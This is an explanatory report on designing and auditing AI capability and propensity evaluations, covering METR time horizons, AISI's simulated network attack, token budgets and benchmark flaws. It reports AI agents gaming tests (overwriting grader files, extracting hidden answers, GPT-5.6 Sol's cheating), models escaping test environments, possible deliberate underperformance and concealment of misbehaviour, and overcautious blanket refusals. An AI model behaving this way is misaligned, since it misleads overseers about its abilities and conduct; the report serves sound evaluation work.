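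Adaptive testing lets evaluators run a benchmark with fewer questions but does not change its validity. The ten questions predict the score on the full set, but this does not show that the full score reflects safety in use, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress. Selection may even favour bad questions. If strong models exploit a shortcut and weak ones miss it, the questions that contain it will have high discrimination, and the procedure will pick them first. Evaluators should therefore filter out such questions before they estimate anything.

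## Building and running a multi-step task test

Question benchmarks measure a model's knowledge, but in many threat models the danger comes from its actions. A multi-step test puts the model in a computer environment with tools, lets it work over many steps, and scores what it achieves. The builder makes many choices, and some can change the result severalfold.

Two well-documented tests show how different those choices can be. METR's time-horizon suite has 228 tasks and measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

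### Choosing a step and writing the task

The threat model determines what the agent should have to do. METR's 2024 example protocol aims to test whether an AI system could carry out harmful projects from start to finish without a person as the bottleneck. Most of its tasks are therefore routine work, such as repairing a server, that such a system would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. METR acknowledges that the protocol would miss a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but bad with computers.

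The next choice is between many narrow tasks and a few long ones. AISI uses both. Its narrow cybersecurity suite contains dozens of capture-the-flag tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering in a self-contained setup. These tasks are quick to run, and a failure points to a particular weakness. But an intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines, and an agent that can do each step alone may still lose track of the whole operation. AISI tests this directly with simulated networks, but it has only two, so the results depend heavily on how its experts designed them.

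A long task must also be one coherent piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault.

The instructions must contain everything the agent needs, because it cannot ask a colleague. This makes the test fair but easier than ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

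Even experienced builders write many faulty tasks. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53 more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Some updates only corrected the time listed for a human to complete the task, but most of the changes dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. Builders therefore need time to repair tasks as well as write them.

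### The environment and the scaffold

"The Last Ones" is a test network of about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI. Experts built it and arranged its weaknesses in a chain that begins once the agent has access to the network. The agent starts without login details and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

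A simulated network is the same for every model, and software can record each step. But this one has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. When a model first completed the attack, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems that somebody had already given it access to. AISI plans to add defences, partly because undefended networks will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. The environment must also keep the agent from escaping. OpenAI's models escaped theirs before the Hugging Face break-in.

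The scaffold can be the same for every model or tailored to each one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), an AISI study of up to 12 models, used one simple loop throughout its main experiment, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and continues. METR chooses a scaffold for each new model, sometimes a developer's own coding agent such as Claude Code. Like AISI, it tunes the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. A common scaffold gives cleaner comparisons between models, while a tailored one comes closer to what a determined user could achieve.

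METR measured the effect of such software when it switched from its own system to Inspect, AISI's open-source one. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old system and 78 minutes with the new one. Two of the five models compared scored significantly higher with the old system, although all the new horizons were within the earlier margins of error.

Long attempts also need some form of memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' setup, whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the software replaced earlier parts of the record with a summary written by the model. This lets the agent continue, but the summary may leave out something it will need later.

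### Success and partial credit

The simplest scoring rule is pass or fail, with a program checking the end state. This takes little effort and leaves little room for argument, but on a hard task nearly every model scores zero, so evaluators can't see whether models are getting closer. Milestones solve this by giving partial credit for intermediate goals. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), an early example from Google DeepMind, used them to show how far an agent got on tasks it could not finish.

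AISI counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes in "The Last Ones". Its chart also marks nine larger milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In the first published results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

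Three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages came from those three complete attempts. A report should therefore give both the average and the number of completions, and preferably the result of every attempt.

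Step counts also give every step equal weight, although one may take a minute and another several hours. The average can be high even when the completion rate is low. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each of 32 steps, independently, it would finish the whole chain only 19% of the time. Milestones measure progress well, but when a threat model requires a complete attack, evaluators still need to count completions.

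### Timing people

Human baselines express a task's difficulty as the time a person needs to complete it, which is easy to understand. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

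Which participants to recruit depends on the threat model. The AI Security Institute lists their expertise, internet access, time limit, and rewards for good work as things to decide. METR's participants are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably be faster.

Paying people to attempt a task costs more the longer the task is. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. He adds that many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Asking experts to estimate how long the task takes is much cheaper, but nobody knows how accurate their estimates are.

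The longest tasks have the weakest human baselines. METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite but measured human times for only five of them. AISI has timed people on more than a third of its narrow cyber tasks but has only a few baselines for the six longest, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The 20-hour figure for "The Last Ones" is also an estimate.

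Leaving out failed human attempts also distorts estimates of task difficulty. If half the people give up, the average time of those who succeed makes the task look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of progress hardly changes, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected because an error that stretches all human times by the same factor also stretches every model's horizon by that factor. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend.

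### The 50% time horizon

METR combines the human times with the agents' results in a single number. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which a model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time serving as the difficulty. When t equals h, P is 50%.

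Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 77% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 23% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. It predicts 80% success on tasks of about 24 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

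In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then climbs almost in a straight line. This challenges the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

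METR's 2024 protocol used a simpler method that needs no curve fitting. It sorted tasks by length into seven levels, with task lengths increasing fourfold from one level to the next, and added up the average success rate at each level to get a total, L. With scores of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the last two, L is 3.34 and the horizon is 4^L/60 hours, or 1.7 hours. Adding more tasks at one level should not shift the score, because each level keeps the same weight. But an unusual pattern of scores can still produce a normal-looking total, so METR advises treating poor results on short tasks combined with fairly good results on month-long ones as a warning that the score is misleading.

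Both methods need tasks that the model fails. If it succeeds on nearly all the longest ones, the data no longer determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. The upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, and the new estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The added tasks were not enough for the next model, Opus 4.6, which had an interval from five to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might move the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

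Small decisions in the analysis also matter more when few tasks in the suite are still hard for the models being tested. A correction to the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it considered readings above 16 hours unreliable. A reading above 16 hours is evidence that the model can do long tasks of this kind, but it gives little information about the longest tasks the model could do.

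Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks extend the range that the suite can measure, but they do not show whether success on checkable work carries over to work that is hard to check.

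Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's time horizon carries over poorly to real work. He compares forecasts that extend METR's trend against internal data from OpenAI and Google, and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. His objection applies more to predicting progress in real jobs from the horizon than to comparing two models on the same suite.

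### Piloting and choosing the number of attempts

A pilot should use a few tasks that the final score will not include. Evaluators can run an existing model on them, have a person follow the same instructions, and fix whatever breaks. Under METR's 2024 protocol, success should approach 100% as tasks get easier, so if a strong model fails five-minute tasks, the fault may lie in the tools or the instructions. A pilot can also save money later, because METR allows evaluators to cut short the hardest tasks when a model obviously has no chance.

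A success rate is less certain when it comes from fewer attempts. The table shows exact 95% intervals for results on "The Last Ones", with a one-sided bound for the model that had no successes.

| Model | Completions | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 26% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
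| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

If the true success rate were 7%, an agent would succeed three or more times in ten attempts only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer successes would be equally rare if the rate were 65%. For zero successes in ten attempts, solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26%. An agent that completes the attack in a quarter of its attempts would therefore fail ten times in a row more than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound below 10% takes 29 failures without a success, and below 5% takes 59.

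The later version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attempts as the first, but if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 37% of the time. Part of the evidence for a real improvement comes from AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the first version could not complete and the later version completed in 3 of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts, a single result can also change the measured completion rate substantially. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder first reported 2 completions out of 10, and AISI's later post gave 3, which raises the apparent rate by half.

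These intervals apply only to this network, however many attempts the evaluator makes. An evaluator who can afford 20 attempts and wants to make a claim about attacks in general may learn more from two attempts on each of ten networks than from 20 attempts on one, provided that ten networks exist. METR runs six attempts on each of its many tasks.

If a safety decision depends on a model staying below a threshold, METR's protocol recommends rerunning the tasks until the 95% interval falls below it, or else treating the model as above the threshold. The calculation has to correct for stopping early. Otherwise, an evaluator who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will clear too many models.

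Evaluators also have to decide whether one success is enough. METR averages results across attempts, both because an agent that succeeds at a routine task 10% of the time will almost never complete a project made up of dozens of them, and because it considers "at least one success" too dependent on luck. But an attacker who can retry without anyone noticing needs only one success. At a 5% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. For that threat model, evaluators should report the chance of at least one success over the number of tries the attacker could plausibly make.

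### Setting the token budget

A token budget limits how much an agent can read and write in one attempt. If the budget is too small, the agent may fail a task it could have finished. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that this mainly affects long tasks. In AISI's and METR's data, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

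AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound. For the strongest models on its narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure calls for some caution because it may be longer than any task in the suite. The longest task AISI described in its earlier post took 12 hours.

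The benefit of a larger budget varies a lot between tests. McFadyen and colleagues measured the average gain when the budget rose from evaluators' usual maximum to a much higher limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
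| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on the benchmark's own scale |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, which helps explain their small gains. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its budget was tiny. Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. An evaluator therefore has to measure how scores change with budget for each test and each new generation of models.

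McFadyen and colleagues check whether a model's score has flattened by comparing its score at the full token budget with its score at half that budget, then converting the difference into points per tenfold increase in budget. Suppose a model scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million. Dividing the 3-point difference by log₁₀ 2 gives about 10 points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak when it is below 1 point per tenfold increase, so this model's score has not flattened.

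An agent's score also depends on whether it can submit more than one answer and whether it gets feedback on each. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic in many cyber tasks, since an intruder finds out immediately whether a login works, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks for a result. Even without feedback, the study counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, and a real user often couldn't tell which answer was right.

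A low token budget is still useful for comparing new models with old ones, so AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in its main time-horizon series. When AISI removed the limit, the best models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Evaluators can measure success at both low and high budgets from the same long attempts by recording how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded. These results indicate what poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do.

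The runs can be cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. The security firm Irregular paid from under $1 to nearly $100 per attempt in a parallel study. But success in AISI's tests rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

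Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when a larger budget mostly prolongs failing attempts. An economical attacker would choose the budget where it is lowest. But that budget is a poor guide to the limit of a model's ability, because some tasks need much more. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

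METR's 2024 protocol set the computing budget for a task at no less than twice what human labour on it would cost. At $50 an hour, a 20-hour task like "The Last Ones" would get at least $2,000 per attempt, far more than AISI's 50-million-token runs cost. METR saw little reason to exceed twice the human cost because agents at the time made poor use of extra computing, but that reason has since weakened, at least in cybersecurity. METR aimed for the whole evaluation to cost less than $2 million and take about a month, so a developer that ran ten a year would spend up to $20 million.

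### Running the test and reading the transcripts

METR's evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although its full set of roughly 1,000 attempts could in theory finish in about a day. It takes longer because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to check the results. Software and language models flag suspicious attempts, including those in which the agent may have cheated, and several people then review them.

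The transcript of an attempt records everything the agent wrote and did, and shows why the attempt failed. AISI points out that a pass rate alone can hide bugs and does not show whether better prompts or tools would have helped. AISI researchers examined 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use.

Under METR's protocol, someone reads every attempt that did not get full marks. This is thorough but slow. At ten minutes each, reading 6,390 transcripts would take more than 1,000 hours, and many of AISI's transcripts are dozens of pages long. An evaluator who can't do this can have a language model sort the transcripts into groups and have people read a random sample from each, including successful attempts.

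To interpret a failure on a multi-step test, a reader needs to know where the model got stuck. AISI built the "Cooling Tower" network to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete the test, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result was little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

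## Checking that a multi-step result is real

A multi-step test has more parts than a question set, and any of them can fail. The task may be impossible, the agent may be able to read the answer, or the grading program may accept a wrong result. The final score doesn't reveal these faults, so an auditor has to check the test before relying on a model's result.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned these checks into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the builders want to measure. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers what builders should report, including faults they cannot remove.

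When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Eight of the ten came with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

### Whether success requires the ability

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. Some of the τ-bench customer-service tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change. A good agent looks up the rule and refuses. But the grader only checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. This is how an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks. It passed 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, which could read the rules and use the tools, scored 35% on the airline tasks, less than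 the agent that did nothing.

Some other τ-bench tasks only require the reply to contain certain text. An agent that pastes the whole database into its answer passes these too, which brings its airline score to 40%. Evaluators can report such scores as the floor, as they would the options-only score of a question set.

The auditor then has to confirm that a capable agent could succeed. Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that runs a known solution from start to finish. If it fails, the fault lies in the task, the environment or the grader. They also recommend looking for odd patterns in pilot runs, such as success only on hard tasks, which suggests a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, agents succeeded at one kind of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found a shortcut in the setup, and removing it lowered success rates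 by 10%.

The environment must also keep the agent away from the answers and the grading files. SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, let agents overwrite the files used to grade their work, so an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, left correct answers in memory where the next program could read them. Builders therefore have to restrict access to the environment and wipe it between tasks.

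The isolation also has to protect systems outside the test. In several cases in 2026, models under cybersecurity evaluation reached real systems, so this tier requires containing agents and monitoring them during a run.

### Whether the grader recognises success

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a program that checks an answer about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris". The program would mark a reply correct even if it said that Paris is not the capital. Running the program again would produce the same wrong mark, so repetition can't reveal the error.

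CVE-Bench had a similar problem. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a particular command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which made success rates 32.5 percentage points too high. In KernelBench, the grader tested each program on different numbers but never on data of a different shape or memory layout. Programs that would have failed under other conditions passed, which made the share judged correct about 31 percentage points too high.

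Graders can also reject good work. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and many of its checks depend on the layout of live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the measured performance of a leading open-source agent by 28 points. Thirteen is 28% of 46, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task. A frozen copy of each site would have prevented the fault.

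A language model can correctly grade a reply that a simple text search would misjudge, but evaluators have to check its grades against human ones. Caban cites a comparison that measured agreement with human graders and corrected for chance, as Scott's π does. A text search scored 0.05, a panel of three models 0.43 and a single small model 0.57, so using more models was evidently no substitute for choosing a good one. Two human graders agreed with each other at 0.84.

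Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 between markers when a score decides whether to release a model. This figure is a convention, and meeting it only shows that the markers are consistent. Of 55 evaluation papers he examined, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share across the field may differ.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

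The most thorough public audits are of SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent sees the code and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests taken from the original project. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Even this review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't specify, such as a function with a particular name. In another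 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so it covers about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The tests for the other 362, which o3 solved consistently, are unlikely to reject correct repairs but could accept wrong ones. An audit of failures is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong repairs.

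If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

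In July 2026, the company withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they did not count any broken tasks that the filter missed.

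The best model's score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 passes, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Weak tests, which can accept incomplete repairs, were the most common complaint for only about 69 tasks. On the others, the model may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original code. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, and subtracting them from the total would not give the true figure.

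The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June. These faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses such benchmarks to help decide how dangerous a model's abilities are.

### Faults in several layers

A test can have moderate faults in several places and be much weaker overall than any one check suggests. Caban divides an agent evaluation into three layers: the tasks, the simulated user or environment, and the grader. If each layer keeps a share V of the valid signal, he argues, the whole evaluation keeps at most

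V₁ × V₂ × V₃.

An evaluation that loses 30% in the first layer, 20% in the second and 25% in the third keeps at most 42% (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75), even though no single layer loses more than 30%.

Caban presents this as a conceptual bound that he has not proved, and it assumes that the losses are independent. To see how much that assumption matters, suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a fault in any of the three layers spoils a task. The layers have faults in 30, 20 and 25 tasks. If the faults are independent, about 42 tasks remain sound. If they overlap as much as possible, 70 remain, and if they never overlap, only 25 do. The product is therefore an estimate in this example rather than an upper limit.

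Some overlap seems likely, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead both the simulated user and the grader. Caban is more concerned about a shared bias. If one developer's models write the tasks, play the user and grade the results, checking each layer separately may miss a bias they all share. The product would then overstate the evaluation's validity.

Finding values for the formula is also difficult. For the retail part of τ-bench, Caban uses 0.62 for the tasks and 0.88 for the simulated users, which gives 0.55 before any loss from the grader. But the 0.62 comes from the airline tasks, 38% of which an agent can pass by doing nothing. Using the retail figure of 6% raises the first value to 0.94 and the product to 0.83. The value for simulated users comes from a comparison with real people, in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the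 user.

An auditor can avoid the formula and its assumption of independence by drawing a random sample of tasks, checking every layer of each one, and counting the tasks that are sound at every layer.

### What transcripts show

The checks so far concern the test itself, but an auditor also needs to know how the agent reached each result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which transcripts changed how a score should be interpreted. Some agents found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs. Others copied a fix from a project's later history. Customer-service agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. A pass rate also doesn't distinguish a coding agent that fails because of a typing error from one that fails by deleting part of the project.

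Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on 13 models and the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Language models reviewed the transcripts, and the researchers then checked each suspect task by hand. They found faults in 25 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

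The researchers scored the models by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the discarded tasks must have averaged only 1.6%. Broken tasks would likely score this low, but so would very hard ones, so the result depends on the manual check. The search also started from failures, which made it less likely to find tasks that were too easy to pass, a fault that the earlier test with a do-nothing agent had found in the same benchmark.

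Transcripts can also reveal differences between models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated user pressed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but the simulated user persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break policy about four times as often.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what to look for before reading the transcripts. Each transcript must include all the instructions the agent received, or evaluators can't tell whether it broke a rule. Evaluators then write a rubric and compare a model's labels with human labels on transcripts they didn't use to write the rubric. Finally, they count how often the behaviour appears in successful and failed attempts. If nearly all the attempts that involved cheating failed, cheating did little to raise the score.

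All this takes time and money. A transcript can contain a million tokens, and a strong model may have to read it several times while evaluators improve the rubric. The model will also mislabel some transcripts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the model flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 18 real cases and 49 honest transcripts, and miss two real cases. People then have 67 transcripts to read instead of 1,000, but a report that counted every flag as cheating would give more than three times the true number of cases.

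Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely reveals more than extra runs, and that looking for one behaviour is easier than performing the task. They are responding to some critics who would rather spend the money on more tasks or more attempts, but they give no cost comparison. Their case is strongest when a test may have a systematic fault, because more runs would only repeat the fault.

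### False failures

Some failures come from the test's setup. In some of the evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and adding missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results, overly strict answer ranges led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

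Scaffolds can also cause false failures. The agent may receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the scaffold and the developer. A model may also refuse a task or stop working without explanation, and a pass-or-fail grader records both as failures. Nor can such a grader detect when a model fails on purpose.

An auditor can sort failures by cause, fix those caused by the test setup and rerun the affected tasks. Successful attempts need the same scrutiny, because fixing only the faults that lower the score will bias the result upwards. In a test of dangerous abilities, a false success may lead to an unnecessary further test, while a false failure may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards.

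### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

How evaluators treat cheating sometimes determines almost the entire result. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

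METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That figure may be too low, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. The last figure is probably too high as a measure of the model's ability to complete long tasks, because finding a hidden answer may be quick even if the task would take a person a long time.

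Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. The new instructions should also state the rules clearly, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

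METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

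The cheating is also evidence about the model's tendencies. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI and outside testers to notice. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

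## Testing what models tend to do: single prompts, simulated situations and automated auditors

METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to cheat while trying to measure its ability, which the cheating made very hard to measure. Evaluators can also test for tendencies directly, using mostly the same methods they use for ability. They can send a model thousands of single prompts, put it in a simulated situation with tools and something at stake, or have a second model invent situations until the first one misbehaves. Tendencies are harder to establish in one respect, because a model can prove it is able to do a hard task by doing it, but a good answer about its own conduct doesn't show how it would act.

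### Refusal rates and longer conversations

A typical single-prompt test sends a model harmful requests and counts the refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) proposes the broader standard of whether the model did the right thing with the input it received. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score while leaving a person in crisis without support. In biology and cybersecurity, a good reply often helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the operational details. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

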